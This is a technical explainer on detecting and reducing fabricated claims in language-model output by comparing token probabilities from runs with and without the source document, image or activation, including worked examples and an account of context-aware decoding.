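# Comparing a model's output with and without its source as a test for fabricated claims

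## What is compared, and what counts as grounded or confabulated

Large language models often work from supplied material, such as search results for answering a question or a photograph to describe. Their answers can contain claims that the material does not support, written as fluently as the rest. One family of methods for detecting or preventing such claims runs the model twice over the same text, once with the material and once with it removed or damaged, and compares each word's probability in the two runs. If a word's probability hardly changes, the word depended little on the material. That alone does not show that the word is made up, and deciding whether it is requires some definitions.

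The *source* can be a document, an image, or an *activation*, which is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer for a given piece of its input.

### Next-token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it takes in the question, the source and the *prefix* (the part of the answer already written) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives an example with a four-word vocabulary and the opening "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.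 The next step, called decoding, picks either the most likely token or a random one drawn in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the prefix, and the model computes new probabilities.

A document enters this computation as more tokens in the prompt, but an image must first be converted into a form the model can process. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, added image input to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters. An encoder turns each patch of the picture into a vector, and a small trained network, the projector, maps that vector into the space of the model's word embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens). The language model then processes the patches exactly as it processes tokens.

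Activations can be supplied to a model in a similar way. An *activation explainer* is a language model that receives another model's activation and describes it or answers questions about it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained an explainer whose prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by an ordinary question, such as whether a piece of text is positive in tone. After the second layer, the program rescales the activation to match the size of the explainer's internal state at each placeholder and adds it to that state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, multiply the activation by a fixed constant and substitute it for the embedding of a special token. In all of these set-ups, an experimenter can remove the source without changing the question or the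 answer.

### The two passes and the contrast score

The *full pass* is the run with the source intact. The *degraded pass* is the run with the source removed, blurred, shuffled or replaced, and with the same question and the same prefix. For any token, the *contrast score* is the difference between its log-probabilities in the two passes. Where the degraded pass simply leaves the source out, this is

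s = log p(token | source, question, prefix) − log p(token | question, prefix).

Suppose a document says that a bridge opened in 1932, and the model's answer so far is "The bridge opened in". The probability that "1932" comes next is 0.60 with the document and 0.02 without it. The score is s = ln(0.60/0.02) = ln 30, or about 3.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which means the document made "1932" thirty times as likely. Later in the answer, the word "engineer" has a probability of 0.30 with the document and 0.25 without it, so the document made it only 20% more likely, and s = ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18. A negative score would mean that the document made the token less likely.

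*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes the log ratio as a standard quantity from information theory, the pointwise mutual information between the source and the token. It is zero when the source makes no difference to that token, given the question and the prefix. The paper uses it to steer what a model writes, in a method called context-aware decoding.

Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, point out that an answer may take a fact from the documents early on and then reason from it, so that the documents influence later tokens only through earlier ones. For example, if the answer already contains "opened in 1932" and repeats the year two sentences later, the degraded pass also has "1932" in its prefix. Both passes then give the year a high probability, and the score is close to zero even though the year originally came from the document.

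The contrast score concerns one token. Many methods compare the whole distribution over the vocabulary instead. Write P for the next-token distribution in the full pass and Q for the one in the degraded pass. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t)/Q(t)],

summed over all tokens t, which is the contrast score averaged over the vocabulary with each token weighted by its full-pass probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence first forms the halfway distribution M = ½(P + Q) and then takes

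JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and lies between 0 and ln 2, about 0.69 nats (or between 0 and 1 with base-2 logarithms). The upper limit is useful because, as *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) observes, log-probability differences and KL divergence become very large when the degraded pass gives a token a probability near zero. For the bridge, grouping all tokens other than "1932" together (which can only understate the difference) gives a KL divergence of about 1.68 nats and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.23. The same calculation for "engineer" gives about 0.006 and 0.002.

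*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) uses a different distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, which accounts for the similarity between token embeddings, so a shift in probability between near-synonyms counts for less than one between unrelated words. *Conditioning sensitivity* is a convenient name for what all these distances measure, which is how much the output probabilities change when the source is degraded.

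The token version and the whole-distribution versions can disagree. Suppose the model, given the document, samples "1931" even though the document lowered that token's probability from 0.05 to 0.02. The contrast score of the written token is about −0.9, but the divergence at that position is as large as before, because it does not depend on which token the model sampled. A detector that treated large divergence as a sign of reliance on the document would accept the wrong year. Divergence does tend to come from content words. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared prompts that reveal something about the user's identity with neutral ones. In the high-divergence cases inspected, twenty tokens out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands accounted for over 90% of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Those tokens were the first parts of content words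 associated with the identity, and generic function words contributed little.

Every version also depends on how the experimenter degrades the source. Yeh and colleagues replace the retrieved documents with random ones, so the prompt still contains documents but they are no longer relevant. When the source is an image, the choice of method can determine the result. Lee and colleagues tested a second model, GLM-5.3, on MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. Removing the images lowered its accuracy by 21.0 percentage points. Moderate noise, or moderate changes in brightness and saturation, produced no clear overall loss, while very heavy noise lowered accuracy by 21.4 points on a large subset of the questions, about as much as removing the images. Low sensitivity may therefore mean that the source was irrelevant, or only that it was degraded too mildly.

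### True, supported, dependent

Three properties of a claim are easy to confuse. A claim may be true. It may be *supported*, meaning that the source states or entails it. And it may be *dependent*, meaning that its probability changes when the source is degraded. Dependence comes in degrees, so classifying a claim as dependent or not requires a threshold.

A claim can be true without being supported by the reference, and this affects how hallucination benchmarks label answers. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) describes two rules for labelling an answer as a hallucination, given a short reference answer. Under the first, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim the reference doesn't support. Under the second, some claim must contradict the reference or be specific and untrue. A correct answer that adds a true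 detail missing from the reference is therefore a hallucination under the first rule but not the second. The first rule also doesn't distinguish claims that are missing from the reference from claims that contradict it, although contradiction is the more serious failure. For example, when Shi and colleagues gave the model LLaMA a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022 and asked how many there were, it still answered "Two". Valjakka and colleagues also tested automatic judges on 900 answers that people had labelled for factual correctness. For most pairings of a judge with an answering model, the judge's labels were closer to the human labels when its instructions followed the second rule. A published detection score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced the labels.

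*HalluLens* (2025) instead defines hallucination as inconsistency with the user's input or the training data, and factuality as agreement with established knowledge. By that definition, a fact correctly recalled from training is not a hallucination, even if the source document never mentions it. A test of whether an answer keeps to its source would still count that fact as unsupported.

Dependence is the least familiar of the three. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) applies it to citations, calling a citation faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and causally affected it. In the paper's example, a model asked for Germany's capital may answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then cite a document that happens to contain the answer. The paper calls this post-rationalization. *Unifying Corroborative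 and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) uses a similar pair of terms, corroborative and contributive attribution.

These are the combinations that cause trouble, or that a detector ought to get right:

| Claim and source | True | Supported | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. The document gives the year, and the model had little idea of it beforehand. | yes | yes | yes |
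| Berlin is the capital of Germany. The document contains the sentence, and the model would have written it anyway. | yes | yes | no |
| The bridge opened in 1923. The document has a misprint, and the answer copies it. | no | yes | yes |
| The bridge is made of steel. The document never mentions the material, and the model learned it in training. | yes | no | no |
| The bridge took nine years to build. The document is silent, and the figure is a guess that the model would make without it. | no | no | no |
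| The bridge's engineer won a medal. The document praises the engineer, and the praise made a medal likelier. | no | no | yes |

A claim is *grounded* here if it is both supported and dependent, and *confabulated* if the answer presents it as coming from the source but the source does not support it. By this definition, the copied misprint is grounded even though it is false. Yeh and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that the retrieved document is relevant, correct and sufficient to answer the question. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it is a strong assumption about search engine results.

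The Berlin case is probably common. Lee and colleagues ran every test a second time without the images, and GLM-5.2 still answered 42.3% of MMMU-Pro correctly, compared with 56.8% with the images and 12.2% for random guessing. On the art questions of MMMU, a related test, it scored higher without the images (63.3%) than with them (56.7%). These results suggest that a detector that treats low dependence on the source as a warning would flag many correct answers, although accuracies do not give the contrast score of any particular answer.

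Dependence in this sense is also narrower than "the model used the source". A model might copy "Berlin" from the source when it would have written "Berlin" anyway. Comparing the two passes cannot distinguish this from post-rationalization, because the probability is high both times. Wallat and colleagues used a different test. They took short phrases from the cited answers of Command R+, a model built for answering with citations, appended them to documents that gave them no factual context, and ran the model again. When the model repeated the original statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited. This is good evidence that the model often attaches citations by matching words, but weaker evidence about where the answers came from, because a model can take an answer from one document and cite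 another.

The invented medal is the hard case for any detector that uses the contrast score, because the claim is confabulated but scores high. Activation explainers produce claims that look similar. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use "confabulation" for verifiably false claims about the text the other model was processing. In one of their examples, the passage was about a historical dynasty, and the explanations named a king it never mentioned. The theme was right, so the activation had presumably influenced the words, but the specific claim was false.

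"Grounded" has other meanings in the literature. Lee, Joo and colleagues (2024) report in *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?* that earlier work usually called a response grounded if it contained the right answer or if a supplied passage entailed it. Their own stricter definition requires the response to use all the necessary facts in the context and add none from outside, such as a YouTube channel that a job applicant never mentioned. The definition is worded in terms of where knowledge comes from, but the formal test checks for support, meaning whether each fact appears in the context, so the Berlin sentence would pass. To test where answers came from, they also built versions of their dataset with altered facts, so that an answer from memory would differ from an answer from the page.

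### Changing the output or flagging it

A program can put the comparison to two uses. In decoding, it applies the comparison before the model picks a token, and the text comes out different. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) describes a decoder that computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the passes at each step and, the larger it is, gives more extra weight to tokens that occur in the source. In monitoring, the program leaves the text alone and attaches a warning to parts of it. Furumai and colleagues replay a finished answer through an open-weight model with and without the reference documents and flag suspect tokens, which works even if a closed commercial model wrote the answer. (They compare internal vectors rather than probabilities, and a trained classifier turns the differences into warnings.)

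Success in one use, decoding or monitoring, does not guarantee success in the other. A monitor's score must separate supported claims from confabulated ones, but a decoder can improve the text on average without its score doing so.

The usual measure of how well a detector separates confabulated items from supported ones is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen confabulated item as more suspect than a randomly chosen supported one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose lower contrast scores are more suspect, three supported tokens score 3.4, 1.1 and 0.18, and two confabulated ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The confabulated token has the lower score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold for raising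 an alarm or on how common confabulation is. A detector whose alarms are mostly right when half the claims are confabulated may therefore raise mostly false alarms, with the same AUROC, when only one claim in a hundred is.

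## What the mathematics says the score can and cannot show

Papers that use the contrast score to detect confabulation usually give the reasoning behind it in a sentence or two. Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, reason that a document should make a faithful reply more likely, while an unfaithful reply should be about as likely without the document as with it. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, assume the same of names, dates and numbers in news summaries: if such a detail is wrong, the article should add little evidence for it. Written out, the argument has three premises:

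1. Confabulated claims come from the model's prior expectations, meaning what it would expect without the source.
2. The degraded pass captures those expectations.
3. Supported claims need the source. Without it, the model would find them much less likely.

It follows that confabulated claims score low and supported claims score high, so a low score indicates a confabulation. This reasoning is valid, but each premise can fail. If confabulations have another origin, or if the degraded pass poorly reflects the model's expectations, the monitor will miss some of them. If the model can produce supported claims without the source, the monitor will raise false alarms.

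### A token as evidence for the source

Write D for the source, t for the next token and c for the question and prefix together. The joint probability of the token and the source factors in two ways:

p(t | D, c) · p(D | c) = p(D | t, c) · p(t | c).

Dividing both sides by p(t | c) · p(D | c) and taking logarithms gives

s = log [p(t | D, c) / p(t | c)] = log [p(D | t, c) / p(D | c)].

The middle expression is the contrast score written as pointwise mutual information, and the one on the right follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a reader can see the question and the answer so far, and knows which documents the model might have had but not which one it had. The score is the logarithm of the factor by which the next token should raise the reader's probability for the actual document. In the bridge example, "1932" had a probability of 0.60 with the document and 0.02 without it, a factor of 30.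 If there were 1,000 equally likely documents, reading "1932" would raise the probability of this one from 0.1% to 3%.

A high score is therefore evidence about which source was in the prompt, not about what that source states. The source's topic or tone can raise the score just as its facts can. For example, a model given a document that praises the bridge's engineer may be more likely to invent a medal for the engineer than a model given a drier document, so the invented medal can score high.

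### Deletion is not an average over sources

The Bayesian reading holds only if p(t | c) is the average over all the sources the model might have had:

p(t | c) = Σ p(D′ | c) · p(t | D′, c), summed over possible sources D′.

Deleting the document runs the model on a different prompt instead of computing this average, and ordinary training does not make the two results agree. A model that is told to answer "according to the document" but is given no document may begin by asking for one, which makes every year unlikely.

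If the score measures evidence for the source, the ratio inside it can't exceed 1/p(D | c), because the average includes the actual document and so can't be smaller than p(D | c) · p(t | D, c). With 100 equally likely documents, the limit is 100. But if deleting the source gives "1932" a probability of 0.002, the ratio is 300, and the reader's probability for the document would have to rise from 1% to 300%. A program can still compute and use this score, but it doesn't measure evidence for the source.

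The mismatch also has a predictable effect on the average score. Let A be the true average distribution and Q the distribution from the degraded pass. If sources come from the pool at random and tokens come from the full pass, then

mean score = (mutual information between source and token) + KL(A‖Q).

The first term is the real influence of the source. The second is never negative and depends only on how badly the degraded pass approximates the average. If deletion makes every year ten times less likely than it is on average, the score of every year in the answer rises by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, even if the model invented the year.

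One remedy is to estimate the average directly. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues did this in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) for 122 kinds of fact, such as the capital of a country, using 600 constructed contexts for each. Their scores varied very little when they sampled new contexts, but they acknowledge that the scores still depend on the kind of context sampled. A monitor built this way would need both the computing time and a defensible pool of alternative sources.

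Another option is to train the baseline. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) fine-tunes one copy of a model on inputs with their correct labels and a second copy on the same labels with the inputs blanked out. The second copy learns how common each label is, so its probabilities are a fair guess made without seeing the input. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) uses prompts containing worked examples instead of fine-tuning, and leaves the inputs blank for the baseline. Both approaches suit tasks with a short list of labels better than free text.

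Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, tried an easier fix. They found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave highly variable probabilities to answers with no context, which is unsurprising because the models weren't trained to estimate them. They therefore kept a short piece of the prompt as the baseline, such as "because" from "The bar closed because". They then divided each multiple-choice answer's probability given the full prompt by its probability given the baseline. Choosing the answer with the highest ratio, instead of the most probable answer, raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on the science questions of OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%. On another science test, ARC-Easy, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Dividing by the baseline removes a bias towards common phrasings, but it presumably also removes some useful prior knowledge.

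### Why zero is not a threshold

Zero looks like the obvious place to draw the line, since a positive score means that the source made the token more likely. But tokens that the model samples from the full pass score above zero on average whether or not the source supports them. Their expected score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q), with P for the full pass and Q for the degraded one. To see that this is never negative, use the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x. Then

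−KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln [Q(t)/P(t)] ≤ Σ P(t) [Q(t)/P(t) − 1] ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

The proof assumes nothing about Q, so it covers every way of degrading the source. Suppose a document never mentions the colour of the bridge. The full pass gives "red", "green" and "grey" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the degraded pass gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The expected score is about 0.03, even though all three answers are unsupported. It is small because the two distributions are close, and a degraded pass that differed more would raise it without making any answer better supported.

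The result applies to tokens sampled at random from the full pass. A decoder that always takes the most likely token may choose one with a negative score. If another model with token distribution R wrote the answer, the expected score is KL(R‖Q) − KL(R‖P). This is positive only when R is closer to the full pass's distribution, P, than to the degraded pass's distribution, Q.

Researchers have had to find thresholds by trial. Nandwani and colleagues scored replies in conversations about a document and found that a threshold of about 1.35, on the original scale, best identified the replies in their development data that human annotators had judged fully attributable to the document. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that predictions on three classification datasets began to go wrong once scores fell to around 0.5 bits (0.35 nats), although some examples with negative scores still got the right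 label. Cao and colleagues tested a threshold of zero, flagging an entity (a name, date or number) if it was missing from the article and its probability was higher without the article than with it. This rule had an F1 score of 0.55 for detecting unsupported entities. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of targets found, and is averaged here over the two classes.) A simple classifier that used only the same two probabilities, but learned its boundary from labelled examples, reached 0.75.

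### High and low scores, supported and unsupported claims

A claim can have a high or low score, and the source can support it or not, which gives four cases. The argument for the monitor allows for only two of them, supported claims with high scores and unsupported claims with low scores.

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | A summary gives the number of asylum seekers in a new proposal, as stated in the article. | An answer names Berlin as Germany's capital, as stated in the document. |
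| **Not supported** | A summary puts a power station in Swansea, but the article only mentions that a man comes from there. | A summary gives a café a name that the model would have guessed without the article. |

The Swansea error comes from the summaries that Cao and colleagues annotated. "Swansea" is in the article, so the article should make the word more likely, and the score can't show that the summary attached it to the wrong thing. Errors like this, which contradict the source, are usually called intrinsic hallucinations, while extrinsic hallucinations are claims the source can neither confirm nor refute. Cao and colleagues found only 55 intrinsic errors among 2,838 entities and left them out of their experiments, so their results don't cover the errors that are hardest to detect with the score. The low count may be specific to the task, because their model learned from one-sentence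 news summaries that often contain facts missing from the article, which would encourage additions more than misreadings. Xu (2023), in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, treats intrinsic errors as the main concern when a model answers from retrieved documents.

Misreading is not the only way for an unsupported claim to score high. Split the source into its topic T and everything else in it. The score then splits as well:

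s = log [p(t | T, c) / p(t | c)] + log [p(t | D, c) / p(t | T, c)].

Suppose "medal" has a probability of 0.01 with no document, 0.12 with any document that praises an engineer, and 0.12 with this one. The first term is ln(0.12/0.01), or about 2.5, and the second is ln(0.12/0.12), or zero. The medal did come from the model's prior probabilities, as the argument requires, but these were conditional on the topic, and removing the document also removed the topic.

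The wording of a context also affects how much it shifts a model's answers. Du and colleagues found that contexts beginning with "Definitely" usually shifted answers to yes-no questions more than plain statements did. For most kinds of question, contexts that denied a fact ("the capital is not ...") also had a different effect from plain statements, sometimes larger and sometimes smaller.

There is some direct evidence against the premise that confabulations come from prior expectations. When Cao and colleagues plotted entities by their probabilities with and without the article, the false ones clustered near zero on both axes, so the model did not strongly expect them in either case. Cao and colleagues had predicted a small change in probability for such entities, but a small change can still produce a large contrast score. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 scores 2.3, while a rise from 0.90 to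 0.99, which is ten times larger, scores 0.1.

Their two probabilities also came from different models. A general pre-trained model gave the probability without the article, and a version trained further on news summaries gave the probability with it. Many true but unsupported entities got a high probability only from a model trained on that particular collection of summaries, and the authors infer that the knowledge came from the training set. A ratio between the two models therefore mixes the effect of reading the article with the effect of the extra training. A monitor should use the same model for both passes.

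The monitor can also make the opposite error, flagging a supported claim because the model can predict it without the source. A probability can't exceed 1, so the score can't exceed −log Q(t). If the degraded pass gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.9, its score can't exceed 0.11 with any document. With a threshold of 1 nat, the monitor would flag every token to which the degraded pass gives a probability above 37%, however plainly the source states the claim.

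Du and colleagues tested how familiarity affects how far a context moves a model's answers by comparing real entities with invented ones. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, contexts moved answers about real entities significantly less for 73 of the 122 kinds of open question and 61 of the 122 kinds of yes-no question. The difference generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest model. Among real entities, how far contexts moved the answers correlated only weakly (−0.23) with how often the entity and its answer appeared together in the training data, so familiarity is only part of the explanation. Still, false alarms should be most common on well-known subjects, and probably more common with larger models.

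A detail correctly flagged as unsupported by the source may still be true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) calls true information that is missing from the document "factual hallucination" and argues that it is acceptable if it improves a summary. In the sample that Cao and colleagues annotated, a perfect detector of unsupported entities would have flagged 441 that were true and 421 that were false or impossible to confirm.

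### The prefix problem

The score measures only what the source adds to a token beyond what the prefix already gives, which is why a repeated "1932" scored close to zero in the bridge example. The same thing can happen within a single name. One article in the collection of Cao and colleagues refers only to "Mr Juncker", and the summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Treat each part of the name as one token and suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities are as follows:

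| Token | With the article | Without it | Contrast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jean-Claude | 0.80 | 0.10 | ln 8 ≈ 2.08 |
| Juncker | 0.99 | 0.96 | ≈ 0.03 |

The article mentions "Juncker" but not "Jean-Claude", yet "Jean-Claude" scores high and "Juncker" scores almost zero. The article made the whole name likely, but nearly all of that effect appears in the first token's score, because after "President Jean-Claude" the surname was easy to guess with or without the article. A monitor that judged each token separately would flag "Juncker", even though it is the part of the name that the article contains.

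The chain rule of probability repairs part of this. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the contrast scores of the tokens add up to the score of the phrase:

2.08 + 0.03 = ln [(0.80 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.96)] = ln 8.25 ≈ 2.11.

Nandwani and colleagues use the same rule to relate a score for the whole reply to scores for its tokens. Summing the token scores means it no longer matters which part of the name carries the information. Averaging them is less suitable, because predictable tokens lower the average. If a ten-token claim has one token that scores 2.08 and nine that score zero, its average is about 0.2.

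Summing still doesn't separate the supported surname from the unsupported first name. Nor does it recover information that entered the answer before the claim began: if every token of a repeated fact scores close to zero, so does their sum. Extending the sum back to the start of the answer would include the first mention, but at the cost of locating the problem. Summed over the whole answer, the score is

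log [p(answer | source, question) / p(answer | question)],

a single number in which one well-supported sentence can hide an invented one. An experimenter could instead delete the first mention from the prefix of the degraded pass, but the two passes would then no longer be continuing the same text. Furumai and colleagues try to correct for information that arrives through the prefix by tracking how strongly each token attends to earlier ones.

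Invented names behave the same way. Once the first token of a made-up surname is in place, the rest may be easy to predict with or without the source. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) tests the hypothesis that a hallucinated token's position in its span affects how easy it is to detect, using signals from a single pass, such as entropy. The contrast score should show a similar effect, because the later tokens of supported and invented names both score near zero and so do little to tell the two apart.

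### What each way of degrading the source tests

Deleting the source tests whether the model would have written the claim with no source at all. Deletion removes the source's facts, topic and tone, as well as the presence of a document, so the score can't show which of these mattered. Replacing the source with neutral filler doesn't avoid the problem, because inputs without content may introduce their own biases, as *Task Calibration* (2024) notes.

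Noise and blur keep part of the source, so they test whether the claim depends on the details they destroy. A blurred photograph of a kitchen still looks like a kitchen, so an invented refrigerator might be about as likely in both passes and correctly score low. But a real refrigerator large enough to remain recognizable would score low too. Experiments are needed to show how selective such contrasts are in practice. Shuffling the words of a text has a similar weakness. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that word order had little effect on how difficult a popular entailment dataset was for the models they tested. This suggests that a shuffled document can still contain most of what a model uses, in which case supported claims would score low.

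If the source is replaced with an unrelated one, the comparison tests whether the claim depends on this particular document. Yeh and colleagues use random documents as the replacement, and they checked whether the distance between the two passes behaved as a measure of reliance should. In all four models tested, the distance was larger for answers written with documents than for answers written without them, and larger for summaries than for answers to questions. The tests used more than 65,000 tokens, enough to make even small differences statistically significant. They also compared averages, so they do not show that the measure is reliable for a single claim.

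A single unrelated document is also a noisy substitute for the average over documents. Suppose the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.039 with one unrelated document and 0.001 with another. The mean probability is 0.02, which gives the original score of 3.4. Scoring against each document separately gives 2.7 and 6.4, with a mean of about 4.6. Because of the logarithm, the average of separate scores is systematically too high. It is always at least as high as the score against the averaged probabilities, and higher whenever the probabilities differ. Using unrelated documents doesn't remove the effect of the topic either, so the invented medal would still score high. A document that praises a different engineer just as much would be a better comparison.

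The narrowest test changes only the statement behind the claim. One of Wallat and colleagues' conditions for a faithful citation is that if the relevant information in the document is altered, the model should either change its statement or arrive at it in some other way. This test can reveal a dependence that removing the document misses. Suppose "Berlin" has a probability of 0.99 with the document and 0.97 without it, for a score of 0.02. If the document is edited to name Bonn as the capital and the probability of "Berlin" falls to 0.30, the score becomes 1.19. The model could evidently take the answer from that sentence, although it may still have relied on memory when the document and its memory agreed.

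However, someone has to find the supporting statement before running this test, and finding it is most of the work of checking whether the claim is supported. The invented medal has no such statement. The closest candidate is the praise, and removing it would lower the probability of "medal" and give the confabulation a high score again.

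## Decoders that contrast text with and without a document

A decoder only has to choose among candidates for the next token, so it doesn't need the threshold that a monitor does. Several papers describe decoders that contrast two passes. The earliest, from 2022, uses a weaker model for the second pass. Two papers from 2023 use the same model for both passes, but one removes the whole prompt from the second pass and the other removes only the document.

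### From a weaker model to a missing document

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) ran a large and a small model on the same text, with nothing removed, and subtracted the small model's log-probabilities from the large one's. One pair was OPT-13B and OPT-125M, which is about a hundredth of the size. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones, so the subtraction penalizes both problems. In one example, the large model gave high probability to repeating "Hawaii" or "Honolulu" and only 0.1 to the correct continuation, "1961", but the subtraction strongly favoured "1961". Human raters preferred the method's text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws at random from the most likely tokens.

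The raw difference can also rank tokens very badly. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so this correct token scored only 0.0006, well below bad continuations. The nonsense token "NetMessage" scored 10.6, because the large model gave it a very low probability and the small model gave it one tens of thousands of times lower. Li and colleagues therefore let the decoder choose only among tokens that are likely under the large model. With this plausibility constraint, "orn" is the only candidate left. The constraint wouldn't help a detector, because the correct token would still score almost zero.

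Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, removes the prompt instead. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied it to language models. With P for the probability given the prompt and Q for the probability without it, each token's new score is

log Q + γ(log P − log Q).

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary decoding, and a larger γ pushes the text further towards whatever the prompt made more likely. The second pass can also use its own prompt describing what to avoid. Image generators can run without a prompt only after special training in which the prompt is sometimes left out. Sanchez and colleagues argue that language models don't need this training, because they learn from limited windows of text and can already continue a text whose beginning is missing. This makes the second pass usable, but its probabilities are still not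 an average over possible prompts.

With γ = 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its accuracy fell from 56.0% to 52.7%, and the three larger LLaMA models also did worse.

Context-aware decoding (Shi et al.) runs the model once with the document and once without it. Both passes include the question and the prefix, so the difference between them is the contrast score.

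DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers, looks similar but compares layers of the model instead of inputs with and without the document. It runs the model once, with the document in place, and subtracts an earlier layer's next-token log-probabilities from the last layer's. Both layers process the same document, so a large difference means that the later layers made a token more likely. That could happen whether the token came from the document or from training, so DoLa can't show whether a claim depends on the source.

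### Context-aware decoding step by step

To write each token, the decoder does the following:

1. It runs the full pass and gets a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
2. It runs the degraded pass, without the document, and gets a second set of logits.
3. For each token, it computes (1 + α) · (full logit) − α · (degraded logit). The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding.
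4. It applies softmax to the results, chooses a token, and adds that token to the prefix of both passes.

Softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits, so the new probability of a token t is proportional to

P(t) · [P(t)/Q(t)]^α.

In other words, the decoder takes the ordinary log-probability and adds α times the contrast score.

Suppose the question is what a bridge is made of, and the only candidates are A, "steel", and B, "iron". With α = 1, the calculation goes like this:

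| | A: steel | B: iron |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the degraded pass, Q | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability in the full pass, P | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Contrast score, ln(P/Q) | −0.37 | 0.81 |
| P²/Q | 0.378 | 1.013 |
| New probability, after dividing by the sum (1.391) | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Ordinary decoding, taking the more likely word, would write "steel". Context-aware decoding writes "iron", and would do so for any α above about 0.17.

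If the document reads "Unlike its neighbours, the bridge is made of iron", the decoder has corrected a mistake. The model initially gave steel a higher probability, and the document shifted the probabilities only partway towards iron. If the document instead reads "The steel bridge replaced an iron one", the mention of iron could easily raise that word's probability from 0.20 to 0.45 as well. The decoder uses only the probabilities, which are the same in both cases, so it would again choose iron, this time replacing a supported answer with an unsupported one.

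A larger α doesn't help. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, show that the log-odds between any two words change in a straight line as α grows:

new log-odds = (1 + α) · (full log-odds) − α · (degraded log-odds).

The preference for "iron" therefore keeps growing without limit, whichever document the model has read.

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) reports a case in which context-aware decoding replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The question was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the document named Michael Gambon. The model answered "Michael Gambon" both with and without the document, but under context-aware decoding it answered "Richard Harris", the first actor. A likely explanation is that the document's mention of "the first Dumbledore actor" raised the probability of Harris, while the probability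 of Gambon was already high without the document and could rise only a little.

### The original results

Shi and colleagues tested eight models on two kinds of task. The first was answering from a document that contradicts what the model learned in training. NQ-Swap takes questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of questions with Wikipedia passages that answer them, and replaces the correct name in the passage with a random one. An answer counts as right if it gives the replacement. MemoTrap asks for a proverb with a changed ending, such as "Better late than early". The second task was summarizing news articles, from the CNN-DM and XSUM collections. These are the results for LLaMA-30B:

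| Test and measure | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, exact match (%) | 9.6 | 37.7 |
| MemoTrap, exact match (%) | 25.8 | 50.6 |
| NQ with the original passages, exact match (%) | 23.8 | 34.0 |
| CNN-DM, FactKB | 76.8 | 87.8 |
| XSUM, FactKB | 47.7 | 66.4 |

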